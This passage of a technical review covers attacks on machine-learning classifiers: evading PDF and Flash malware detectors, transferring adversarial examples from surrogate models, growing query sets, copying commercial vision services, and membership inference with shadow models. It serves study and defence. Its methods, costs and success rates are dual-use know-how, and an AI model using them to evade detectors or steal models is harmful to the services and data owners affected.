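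For the limited-knowledge attack, they drew 100 files from the test set, a fifth as many as the target had trained on. They labelled these files with the target's answers, which a no-query attacker could not do. But they report that the true labels gave similar results, because the targets classified almost every test file correctly.

They attacked a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary (an RBF kernel) and a small neural network. They then measured the share of malicious files each one missed when its threshold allowed 0.5% false alarms.

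| Target | Without mimicry | Effect of adding mimicry (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always evaded after 5 to 10 added keywords | Less success, with perfect or limited knowledge |
| RBF SVM | Harder to evade than the linear SVM | Much more success with perfect knowledge, no significant gain with limited knowledge |
| Neural network | Much harder to evade than either SVM | More success, with perfect or limited knowledge |

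The first column describes the attacks with perfect knowledge. Attackers with only 100 surrogate files did slightly worse without mimicry.

The linear SVM was easy to evade because its gradient is the same everywhere. The attacker added the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next. The neural network was harder to evade because its score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search often stalled near the start. The mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow.

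Biggio and colleagues introduced mimicry partly to help attackers whose surrogate is unreliable. It helped against the neural network, but they note in the 2014 chapter that it brought limited-knowledge attackers no significant improvement against the RBF SVM. One possible reason is that the attacker could only add keywords, so a malicious file that already contained more of some keyword than harmless files do couldn't be made to match them.

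The attacker had several advantages in this experiment. The surrogate files came from the same collection as the training files, the attacker knew the type of classifier, and the keyword list came from the target's training set. An attacker who gathered PDFs elsewhere would have to guess the list. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of matching data can be enough, at least against detectors of that period, but it doesn't test data from a different distribution.

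### Flash files and the wrong kind of surrogate

A surrogate can also fail because it is the wrong type of model. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) studied malware detectors for Flash, a discontinued format for web animations. The paper defines an attack with surrogate data, much like the one on PDF files, but in its experiments the attacker has the target's own training data and uses a different learning algorithm from the target's.

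Maiorca and colleagues had 6,635 Flash files, of which 2,209 were malicious, and trained on half of them. The features were counts of 50 structural elements and system calls, and the attacker could only increase the counts. One target was a random forest. A forest's output jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient, and even an attacker who knows everything about it needs another way to choose which counts to increase. Maiorca and colleagues therefore trained an RBF SVM on the same files as the forest and used it to compute the attacker's changes.

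Before the attack, the forest detected more than 98% of the malicious files, even at a threshold that allowed only 2% false alarms. After 100 changes per file, it still detected 40% at a threshold that allowed 5%. The SVMs, which were attacked with perfect knowledge, detected none. The transferred attack therefore did a lot of damage, but much less than the direct one.

An attack designed for forests might have done better, so Maiorca and colleagues don't conclude that forests are safer. The surrogate was trained on the same data as the target, so a data mismatch can't explain any of the shortfall. An attacker who trained the surrogate on other Flash files would probably have had a data mismatch as well.

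They also replaced the mimicry term with a simpler method, running each search twice, once from the malicious file and once from a harmless file that they had adjusted to respect the limits on changes. This makes the search less likely to get stuck, as it did with the neural network in 2013. Demontis and colleagues do the same for non-linear classifiers.

According to Maiorca and colleagues, an altered file can get past a detector in two ways. It may land in a blind spot, a region with no training data, where the detector's answer is more or less accidental. Or it may have the same feature values as harmless files, so no detector that relies on those features can tell them apart. This difference affects whether an attack transfers from one detector to another, because two detectors can easily have different blind spots, but a file that looks harmless in every feature should get past any accurate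 detector that uses the same features.

### A linear example

Most altered inputs lie between these extremes, and whether they transfer depends on how similar the two models are. A linear classifier with two features illustrates this.

Suppose the target's weights are (2, 1), so its score is 2x₁ + x₂ plus a constant. An input scores 1, and the attacker wants to lower its score to 0, where the label changes.

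With white-box access, the attacker moves the input in the direction opposite the weight vector, which is the shortest way to the boundary. Each unit of movement lowers the score by the length of the weight vector, √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.236, so the attacker needs a step of 1/2.236 ≈ 0.447.

Now suppose the attacker can't see these weights and has a surrogate with weights (1.5, 1.5). Moving against the surrogate's weights lowers the target's score by

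(2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5) / √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.121

per unit, so the attacker needs a step of 0.471. This is only 5% longer than the white-box step, even though the surrogate's weights are visibly wrong.

A surrogate with weights (−0.5, 2) is much worse. Each unit of movement lowers the target's score by only

(2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 2) / √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 0.485

and the attacker needs a step of 2.06, or 4.6 times the white-box step. This surrogate has the wrong sign for the first feature, so the attacker raises a feature that should go down.

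The attacker also can't tell when to stop, because the target's score is hidden, so it makes sense to use the whole budget. Suppose the input has a score of 1 on the second surrogate too. The surrogate's label changes after a step of 0.485, but by then the target's score has only fallen to about 0.76. The attack fails if it stops there, but eventually succeeds if it continues in the same direction.

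The result also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. The steps above use straight-line distance. With images, researchers often limit the largest change to any single pixel, and the attacker does best by changing every feature by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With keyword counts, the limit is on the total change, and the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest weight.

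| Weights the attacker uses | Straight-line step | Equal change to both features | Change to one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), white-box | 0.447 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.471 | 0.333 | 0.5 or 1 |
| (−0.5, 2) | 2.06 | Never works | 1 |

If the attacker changes both features by the same amount s, the first surrogate works as well as the target itself, because only the signs of the weights matter and the surrogate has those right. The second surrogate is useless because it leads the attacker to raise the first feature and lower the second, which raises the target's score by 2s − s = s instead of lowering it.

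If the attacker changes one feature, only the choice of feature matters. The first surrogate rates the two features equally, so the attacker may pick either. This may explain why 100 PDF files were enough against the linear SVM, because the surrogate only had to identify the few keywords with the most favourable weights rather than learn all of the target's weights.

### Gradient alignment

For small changes to the input, a linear approximation of a nonlinear model such as a neural network is often good enough. Demontis and colleagues use this approximation to extend the argument to other models. Let ℓ be the target's loss on an input whose true label is known. The loss grows as the target's answer gets worse, and its gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast it rises with each feature. A small change δ to the input then raises the loss by roughly δ·∇ℓ, which is the change in each feature times the slope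 for that feature, summed over all features.

The attacker can compute only the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂. With a straight-line budget of ε, the best change on the surrogate is a step of length ε along ∇ℓ̂. The target's loss then rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the gradients are identical and cos θ is 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box damage that survives transfer. In the linear example it is 0.949 for the first surrogate and 0.217 for the second, and dividing 0.447 by these numbers gives back the steps of 0.471 and 2.06.

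A cosine of 0.217 is low with two features but would be unusually high with hundreds. Two random directions in a digit image of 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.036, in magnitude. An alignment of 0.2 between two separately trained networks would therefore mean that they had learned something in common. It could also be enough for an attacker. Demontis and colleagues point out that large inputs and loosely constrained training lead to large gradients, so tiny changes can be enough to fool the model. Even a change several times larger than the white-box one may then go unnoticed.

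The attacker can't influence the length of the target's gradient in the formula, because it depends only on the target. Demontis and colleagues found that, within each type of classifier, the versions with stronger regularisation (a penalty on complexity during training) had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. The angle depends on both the target and the surrogate, so the attacker can influence it through the surrogate data.

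A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss on a given input would vary if the attacker trained the same kind of surrogate many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same distribution. If the loss varies a lot, a change computed on any one of these surrogates probably exploits quirks of its training sample that the target won't share. The loss varies less for simpler models, so an attacker may do better with a simple surrogate than with one as complex as the target.

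To test this, they trained six types of classifier to separate handwritten 8s from 9s, each in a simple and a complex version. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on another 5,900 with true labels, without querying the target. They also ran tests on Android malware and faces. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's, and simpler models usually made better surrogates.

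Both sets of 5,900 digits came from the same collection, so this is again the best case for the attacker. The measure of variability also assumes matching data. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues suggested training several surrogates and averaging them, which should cancel out some of the quirks of individual samples. But if all the samples are Belgian, every surrogate will be wrong about German signs in similar ways, and averaging won't remove those shared errors.

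An attacker can't use the cosine to pick the best surrogate either, because calculating it requires the target's gradient. A defender can calculate it, and so can a researcher who controls both models.

### Features that predict well and break easily

The cosine measures how similar two models are but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that separately trained models learn the same features of the data, which predict the label well on ordinary inputs but are easy for an attacker to change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) is the best-known statement of this idea.

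For example, the attack on PDF detectors most often added the keywords "/Linearized", "/OpenAction", "/Comment", "/Root" and "/PageLayout". These occur mainly in legitimate files, so any competent learner will treat them as a sign that a file is harmless. But an attacker can insert comments or extra pages without changing the malicious code. Two detectors trained on different files would both learn this association, so the same additions would fool both.

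Images could work the same way, though the features are harder to name. Suppose a faint pattern of edges around the lettering helps to identify stop signs in both Germany and Belgium. Recognisers trained in either country could rely on it, and an attacker who disturbs the pattern could fool both. But suppose the Belgian team filmed most of its stop signs with a camera that left a slight blue tint. A surrogate could learn to rely on the tint, and the attacker would waste effort removing a colour that the German recogniser doesn't use.

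On this account, surrogate data works well if the same fragile features predict the same labels as in the target's training data. The two distributions could differ a lot in other ways, such as the weather or the mix of signs, without weakening the attack much.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Models with identical training data have the same features available to them, so if that were all that mattered, attacks should transfer between them almost perfectly. They didn't in the Flash experiment, or in *TransferBreaker* when only the random seed differed. The training data seems to only partly determine which of the available features a model uses.

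### A bound on transfer from 2025

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, argue that most methods for improving transfer rest on intuition, and try to give them a more rigorous basis. They consider a distribution of models that the attacker might face, rather than a single target. The attacker draws surrogates from another distribution, which the attacker chooses.

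For an altered picture x̂, let R_T be its average rate of failure over possible targets and R_S its average rate of failure over possible surrogates. (Their definition is more general and uses a loss.) The attacker wants R_T to be low but can only work on R_S. Their main result has the form

R_T(x̂) ≤ max R̂_S(x̂ + e) + D/c₁ + c₂r + ε

- The first term is the failure rate on the K surrogates that the attacker actually has, after the worst small shift e of the picture. It is low only if the attack still works when the picture changes slightly. Zheng and colleagues call such a solution a flat minimum.
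- D is the discrepancy between the surrogate and target models. It counts only differences that show up on pictures that already work against the surrogates, meaning those whose failure rate R_S is at most r.
- c₁ and c₂ are constants that must satisfy a condition linking them. In some versions of the bound, a larger c₁ reduces the weight of D but requires a larger c₂.
- ε (here a statistical error, not the attack budget) allows for the attacker having only K surrogates. It shrinks as K grows.

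In the simplest version, D is the largest difference between R_T and R_S over all pictures that work against the surrogates, and the term c₂r disappears. If a picture fails on 5% of surrogates and D is 0.3, it fails on at most 35% of targets, ignoring shifts and statistical error.

This version is nearly true by definition, since the gap for one picture can't exceed the largest gap for any such picture. The versions with other measures of discrepancy involve more mathematics, but nobody can calculate D for any of the versions without access to the targets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and use D only as a guide to choosing surrogates.

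The statistical error is also large for realistic numbers of surrogates. With ten surrogates, 95% confidence and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it is roughly 8 if the shifts can be as large as the attack budget. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

This bound covers altered pictures, unlike the domain-adaptation bound on a surrogate's error, so it is closer to what an attacker needs to know. But it compares models rather than data. Surrogate data matters only through the models trained on it, and the bound doesn't predict how D changes when the data does. As they point out, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, two very different designs of image network, can be far apart even with the same training data.

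They advise combining surrogates with different weaknesses and looking for a change that still works when the picture shifts slightly. For each surrogate, their attack computes the small shift that best undoes the deception, then adjusts the picture to fool the surrogate despite that shift. On two image collections, they report higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks, and they argue that earlier methods usually addressed only one or two of the relevant factors.

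Demontis and colleagues instead recommend a simple surrogate whose loss is smooth to begin with. The two approaches are compatible, since both avoid changes that exploit the quirks of a single model. An attacker who has only Belgian photographs can follow either one, by training one simple network or several different networks. Any of these networks would still learn from the same photographs, and neither theory predicts how much that would reduce the attack's success against a German target.

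## What does a limited number of queries add?

An attacker who can send the target even a few hundred inputs can use its answers as labels for the surrogate data instead of labeling it by hand. These labels include the target's mistakes, so the spammer in the earlier example could discover that the filter lets through spam that contains an invoice number.

Queries also remove the need for surrogate data with the same set of labels as the target classifier. The German recogniser gives every Belgian photograph one of its own 43 labels, even if the sign has no German counterpart. Such a label misidentifies the sign but still shows how the recogniser behaves, which is what the attacker wants to imitate.

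### Why queries are scarce

Queries usually cost money. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), a study of copying image classifiers, puts the price of commercial image recognition at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. A service may also set a quota, and a customer who sends far more pictures than others do may attract attention. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) designed the attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* with both limits in mind.

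Each answer may also contain little information. If the target returns only its most likely label out of 43, one query gives the attacker at most log₂ 43 ≈ 5.4 bits.

If the target returned exact probabilities instead of only a label, an attacker could measure its gradient without a surrogate by changing one pixel value at a time and observing how the probabilities change. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so each step on one picture would take about 3,072 queries. If the target returns only a label, a small change to one pixel usually leaves that label unchanged.

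An attacker queries the target while training a surrogate, and can then attack any number of pictures without further queries. In *What Should They Look Like?*, Moraffah, Xiao and Liu regard this as the main practical advantage of surrogates over attacks that query the target for every picture.

The attacker still has to decide which inputs to send. Sending every possible input is impossible, because even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels each has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits. Sending random inputs doesn't work either. When Papernot and colleagues queried a target with random noise, their surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's usual inputs. *Copycat CNN* reports that when a target classified three million images of random pixels, it assigned few or none to some classes. Surrogate data gives the attacker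 inputs that produce more varied responses from the target.

### Growing a data set from a few seeds

Papernot and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only labels and has no large data set. The attacker starts with a few pictures and makes the rest. To attack a sign recogniser, they would:

1. collect a small seed set of sign photographs;
2. choose a type of surrogate that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images;
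3. send every new picture in the set to the target and record its label;
4. train the surrogate on the labelled pictures;
5. make one new picture from each picture in the set, add the new ones to the set, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 uses the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of how fast each of its outputs changes with each pixel. For a picture x that the target labelled y, the attacker needs only the row for y. The new picture is

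x′ = x + λ · sgn(∇F_y(x))

where F_y(x) is the surrogate's probability for y and sgn keeps only the sign of each slope. Every pixel therefore moves up or down by the same amount λ, which was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker computes all this on the surrogate, so it costs no queries. The surrogate's output changes quickly in this direction, so a new label from the target is more useful there than in a direction where nothing happens.

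A positive step raises the surrogate's probability for y, so at first the new pictures move deeper into their class, away from its boundary. Papernot and colleagues later found that the surrogate matched the target better when they reversed the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest this is because repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond the allowed range. Another possible reason is that the reversed steps move the pictures towards the boundary, where the target's labels are hardest to predict.

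The set doubles each round, so n seeds require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds that is 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can let the set double for only σ rounds and afterwards extend just κ randomly chosen pictures per round. The total is then

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

### Digits from the test set and digits drawn on a trackpad

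Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They uploaded 50,000 training images to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a network on them and showed users only the network's predicted labels. The network's accuracy was 94.97%.

They then attacked it twice, with different seeds. The first set was 150 images from the MNIST test set, which have the same distribution as the training data. The second was 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad and converted to the same format. The second attack directly tests surrogate data of the right type but a different distribution.

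| | 150 MNIST seeds | 100 hand-drawn seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's accuracy before any new pictures | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| After 2 rounds | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| After 4 rounds | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| After 6 rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Altered digits that the target misclassified | 84.24% | 78.72% |

The mismatch slowed the surrogate's learning far more than it weakened the attack. By the formula above, the surrogate that started from hand-drawn seeds needed 6,400 queries to reach 67% accuracy, while the one that started from MNIST seeds reached 65% with 600. Yet the final attack success rates differed by only 5.5 percentage points. After six rounds, the surrogate with hand-drawn seeds was still improving and the other had levelled off, so more queries might have narrowed the gap.

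The MNIST attacker had 50% more seeds and, by the same formula, made 9,600 queries rather than 6,400, so some of the difference may come from the quantity of data rather than its distribution. The mismatch was also mild, since both sets contained the same ten digits in the same format, and in both attacks the researchers altered pictures from the MNIST test set.

They shifted every pixel of the digits by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down according to the surrogate's gradient. That is about 77 of 255 grey levels, compared with an average of about 6 in the 2013 attack on a linear classifier of 3s and 7s. People could still read the digits, but as the changes grew, the target labelled most of them 4 or 8, whatever they had been. This would be enough for an attacker who wants any wrong answer, but not for one who needs a stop sign to be labelled as a particular speed limit.

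### Sign photographs and commercial services

Papernot and colleagues trained their own traffic-sign target on 35,000 GTSRB photographs. They took the seeds from GTSRB's test set, so this experiment doesn't show how well foreign signs would work as seeds. The paper reports only the range of success rates across surrogates, so the table doesn't give a separate rate for each one.

| Seeds | Queries after 6 rounds, by the formula | Surrogate's accuracy |
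|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32,000 | 60.12% |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 71.42% |

With the same change of 0.3 per pixel value, after rescaling, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs, while the surrogates misclassified nearly all of them. Attacks made with the less accurate surrogate transferred as well as the others or better, so a surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples will work.

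The attacker needed a lot of queries here. If the set doubled every round, the larger experiment used almost twice as many labelled pictures as the target had trained on, though the attacker had to collect only 1,000 of them.

Attacks on digit classifiers from Amazon and Google needed far fewer queries. The researchers uploaded MNIST to both companies' services, which trained models that reached about 92% accuracy. They started each attack from 100 test images and tried two surrogates, a neural network and logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities). The percentages are the shares of altered digits that the targets misclassified.

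| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With reversed steps and random selection of pictures, the logistic surrogate did better against Google's model with 2,000 queries than it did with 6,400 without these refinements, so the choice of inputs can matter more than their number. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was itself a logistic regression. Against that model, increasing the number of queries from 800 to 6,400 improved a logistic surrogate's result by only a quarter of a percentage point.

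Papernot and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the surrogate's design has little effect on transfer. When they tested nine designs against a digit classifier, success rates at the same size of change ranged from 43% to 76%, and the most successful surrogate had the same design as the target. If an attacker guesses the design badly, the success rate could fall by more than it did with the trackpad digits in the MetaMind experiment.

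### Copying a model with pictures of something else

Model extraction means copying a target's behaviour by training another model on the target's answers to queries. The attacker may want the copy itself, for example to avoid paying for the original, or may use it as a surrogate. Researchers usually judge the copy by its accuracy on the target's task.

Orekondy and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs relevant pictures to copy a classifier. They trained four target classifiers and copied each one using pictures drawn at random from several sources. One source was OpenImages, which, like ImageNet, is a large public collection of everyday photographs. For each picture, the attacker received the target's probabilities for all classes.

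| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy from target's own training images | Copy from a pool that includes them | Copy from ImageNet | Copy from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 68.3% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 48.9% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

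The attacks in the last three columns used 60,000 queries each. ImageNet shares only 1% of the bird classes, yet the copy made with it came within about 2 points of the copy made with the target's own bird photographs. This is partly because there were only about 6,000 bird photographs to train on, a tenth of the number of ImageNet queries.

In the eye-disease test, the copy made with ImageNet images had 82% of the target's accuracy. That figure overstates the result, because guessing among five equally common grades already gives 20% accuracy. The copy recovered about 73% of the target's improvement over guessing.

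A picture of a dog can help an attacker copy a bird classifier. The target gives the dog some probability of being each species, and those probabilities depend on the colours, textures and shapes that the target uses to tell birds apart. With enough pictures, the copy can learn to respond to the same features. It doesn't matter if the target labels a dog "sparrow", because the copy only has to match the target's outputs.

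Orekondy and colleagues also tried to choose queries more carefully, which helped most when the attacker already had some suitable data. Their method sorts the attacker's pictures into categories, samples from some of them, and learns which categories to prefer. It rewards pictures on which the target is confident, a spread of different answers, and pictures on which the copy's answers still differ from the target's. When the pool contained the target's own bird photographs, the copy reached 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. With only unrelated collections, the method saved far fewer queries. On eye disease it helped little because the target was confident about everything, including irrelevant pictures.

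Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service that describes faces. They had to query it with pictures containing faces, because it returned nothing for other images. They spent $30, which pays for 15,000 to 30,000 queries at their quoted prices, and their copy reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. They measured this on test pictures that the service had labelled and the researchers had screened.

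### Few relevant pictures or many unrelated ones

*Copycat CNN* first appeared in June 2018, and its 2021 version tests the attack on seven tasks. The attacker's task is harder in one respect than in the Knockoff Nets experiments, because the target returns only its top label. To compensate, the attacker uses about three million pictures from ImageNet and a similar collection. After the target labels them, the attacker repeats or drops pictures to even out the classes. The table gives each copy's accuracy as a share of the target's.

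| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy from the task's own kind of image | Copy from unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 human actions | 69.2% | 58.3% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| 9 kinds of object | 95.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Pedestrians | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 92.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| 30 traffic signs | 97.9% | 84.2% | 100.0% |

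Unrelated pictures worked better every time, but again with far more queries. The traffic-sign copy used 30,000 sign pictures in one case and about three million unrelated pictures in the other. The paper's method also allows small sets to be enlarged with altered versions of the same pictures, so the 30,000 may include near-duplicates. The experiment shows that using many more pictures can make up for their being unrelated, but not that a single unrelated picture is more useful than a picture of a sign.

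Smaller sets reduce the difference in quantity but don't remove it. The researchers needed only 100,000 unrelated pictures to make a copy of the sign classifier with more than 90% of the original's accuracy. They needed 500,000 for the classifiers of facial expressions, pedestrians, house numbers and actions.

*Copycat CNN* also compares two networks trained on the same sign pictures, one with true labels and the other with the target's answers. The second was 99.5% as accurate as the first, so querying the target saved the work of labelling but didn't improve accuracy. For human actions, the target's answers raised accuracy by 36% relative to the original labels, though from a low starting point. The benefit of a target's labels therefore varies a lot by task. An attacker who wants to evade the target might also gain from reproducing its mistakes, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

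A copy's accuracy depends on how much the target reveals about its predictions and on the number of queries. Orekondy and colleagues found that restricting a 256-class target to its top label cut the copy's accuracy to between 76% and 84% of its original level. Showing the two highest probabilities raised it to 91%, and showing all probabilities to two decimal places raised it to 99%. Against Microsoft's emotion-recognition service, the label-only attack in *Copycat CNN* reached 90.3% of the service's accuracy with one million queries, which cost $1,000, 96.2% with 1.5 million and 96.4% with three million.

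The researchers estimated that labelling the sign classifier's 31,775 training images would cost $1,120. Querying the classifier to label 100,000 unrelated pictures would cost $100, at $1 per 1,000 queries. Including the cost of collecting sign photographs, which these figures leave out, would make copying look even cheaper by comparison.

Some of the success may come from a shared starting point. Orekondy and colleagues built both the target and the copy from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so the two had a lot in common before the first query. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested their attack with an attacker who also used public pretrained networks, and included small networks for GTSRB and another image collection. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked well even with a different type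 of network, provided that the target and the copy had both started from pretrained ones. A recogniser trained from scratch on German signs may therefore be harder to copy.

Later attacks generate their own queries instead of using public pictures. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that these attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. An attacker can therefore make up for a lack of surrogate data by sending far more queries.

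Some recent work still uses the older methods as reference points. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence against copying, still describes attackers who query with surrogate or generated data. It says that copies made by stepping along the Jacobian are much less accurate than others, because that method aims at the target's decision boundaries rather than its overall accuracy. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two test attacks. It splits each data set into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing. Because the attacker's data match the target's, the experiment doesn't show what the same number of queries would achieve with mismatched data.

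The prices and success rates from 2016 to 2021 apply to the image networks and services of that time, and an attacker couldn't rely on them now. The diminishing returns from extra queries in several of these experiments are more useful to know than any single figure.

### Accurate copies that make poor surrogates

A surrogate can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still be of little use for making adversarial examples. Moraffah and colleagues compared attacks on three collections of small images and allowed each attack four million queries. When the target returned full probabilities, adversarial examples made with Knockoff Nets surrogates fooled it on 25% to 37% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The rate was 15% to 35% for the Jacobian method of Papernot and colleagues, far lower than on handwritten digits. Moraffah and colleagues report 85% to 94% for their own attack.

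They blame the older methods' choice of query data, which they consider unrepresentative of the region near the target's decision boundaries. Data can have this problem even when it comes from the right source. For example, a clear German photograph of a stop sign matches the training distribution but reveals little about where the target divides "stop" from "speed limit". An image halfway between the two signs might reveal more.

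Their attack therefore trains a generator, a network that produces pictures for each class. One term in its objective moves the pictures towards a boundary by reducing the gap between the surrogate's probability for the intended class and its probability for the nearest other class. Another term spreads the pictures over the boundaries with all the other classes. The surrogate trains on the target's answers to these pictures. The attacker later alters real pictures both to fool the surrogate and to move each one towards the closest generated picture.

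The generator needs real pictures to start from. Moraffah and colleagues tried CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a subset of CINIC-10, which has the same classes but takes its photographs from ImageNet. Success rates stayed between 81% and 85%, so changing the source made little difference to this attack when the classes matched. This attack generates its own queries, so the source might matter more to an attacker who sends the photographs themselves to the target.

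Their evidence for the cause is less convincing than their success rates. They report that surrogates from earlier attacks had accuracies from 60% to more than 90% but agreed with the target on fewer than 20% of samples. If the target is accurate, both figures can't describe the same ordinary test pictures, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of pictures. The agreement figure presumably refers to other inputs, but the paper's definition doesn't specify which.

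They also cite a theorem that the number of queries needed to learn a random deep network can grow exponentially with its depth, and infer that building a faithful surrogate is infeasible. But trained sign recognisers are not random networks, and an attacker doesn't need a surrogate that matches the target on every input. A further experiment suggests that the surrogate isn't the only weak point. With the surrogate held fixed, adding the two boundary terms to the generator raised success against one CIFAR-10 target from 71.2% to 89.5%, because the attacker had learned more about which altered pictures to look for.

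### Was this picture in the training set?

An attacker can also combine surrogate data with queries to learn about the target's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the classifier on its patients' scans, this could reveal that a certain person was a patient there.

The attack relies on the fact that many models are more confident about the examples they trained on than about new ones. The attacker doesn't know how large this difference is for the target, so they measure it on models of their own, called shadow models. They would:

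1. split the surrogate data in two and train a shadow model on one half;
2. give the shadow model both halves and record its probabilities, marking each record as "member" or "non-member";
3. repeat this with other splits to get more examples, if needed;
4. train a small classifier to tell members from non-members by these probabilities;
5. send the record in question to the target and give the target's probabilities to the small classifier.

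This can take as few as one query per record, because the attacker does all the training on their own computer. Copying a model takes thousands of queries because the attacker has to learn its whole function.

Suppose the shadow models give a top probability above 99% to 90% of members and 30% of non-members, and the attacker labels every record above 99% a member. If half the records tested are members, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of those labels will be correct. If only 1% are members, about 3% will be correct. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect membership.

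A distribution mismatch can make the threshold nearly useless. If the target trained on much more data than the shadow models, it might assign more than 99% confidence to almost every ordinary scan, whether or not the scan is a member. The attacker would then call nearly everything a member and do little better than chance. So the surrogate data has to reproduce the difference in confidence between members and non-members, even if its scans look different from the target's.

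Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced shadow models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained many shadow models to imitate the target, and considered attackers who had matching data, noisy versions of real data, or artificial records. Their attack worked against models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's services.

Salem, Zhang and colleagues relaxed these requirements in *ML-Leaks* (2019). They used a single shadow model and, in one version of the attack, trained it on a data set from a different task. This often worked about as well as using matching data. Their small classifier received only the highest few probabilities, in descending order and without class names, so the two models could have different classes. The shadow model only needs to become overconfident in a similar way to the target, whereas a surrogate used to fool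 the German recogniser needs similar weaknesses at the level of pixels.

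## How much does a distribution mismatch reduce the attacker's success?

To measure how much a mismatch reduces an attacker's success, a researcher needs two surrogates that differ only in whether their training data matches the target's. The researcher uses each surrogate to alter the same pictures with the same attack, then compares how often each set of altered pictures fools the target.

Comparing a white-box attack with an attack that uses a surrogate trained on different data overstates the effect of the mismatch, because the white-box attacker also has the target's weights. In *TransferBreaker*, speech attacks were less successful than a white-box attack even when the surrogate was trained on the target's own training data.

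Several large experiments on images have varied the data since 2023, but not all of them include the right comparison.

### Photographs from Bing and Google

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, collected separate data for the attacker and the target. They used three two-class tasks: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task they downloaded one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google, with about 14,000 pictures per set on average. They removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, kept 5,000 per class, and used 3,500 of those for training.

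They then varied three things, whose initials roughly spell the name DUMB:

- the dataset source, Bing or Google;
- the model architecture, which was AlexNet, ResNet18 or VGG11, three well-known image networks;
- the balance of the two classes in the training set, from 50/50 to 20/80.

This gave 24 models per task and 72 in total. For each of seven attacks, they made a set of 300 adversarial examples on every model and tested each set on all 24 models for that task, which took 12,096 tests. Another 864 tests used simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square. The total was 12,960.

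The researchers trained only one model for each combination, so when source, architecture and balance all match, the surrogate is the target itself. A fair test of the source therefore needs a surrogate and target that differ in architecture or balance. For example, one could attack a ResNet trained on Bing pictures with two AlexNets, one trained on Bing pictures and one on Google pictures. Even then, the Bing AlexNet learned from the same photographs as the target, because no attacker in this experiment has fresh pictures from the target's source.

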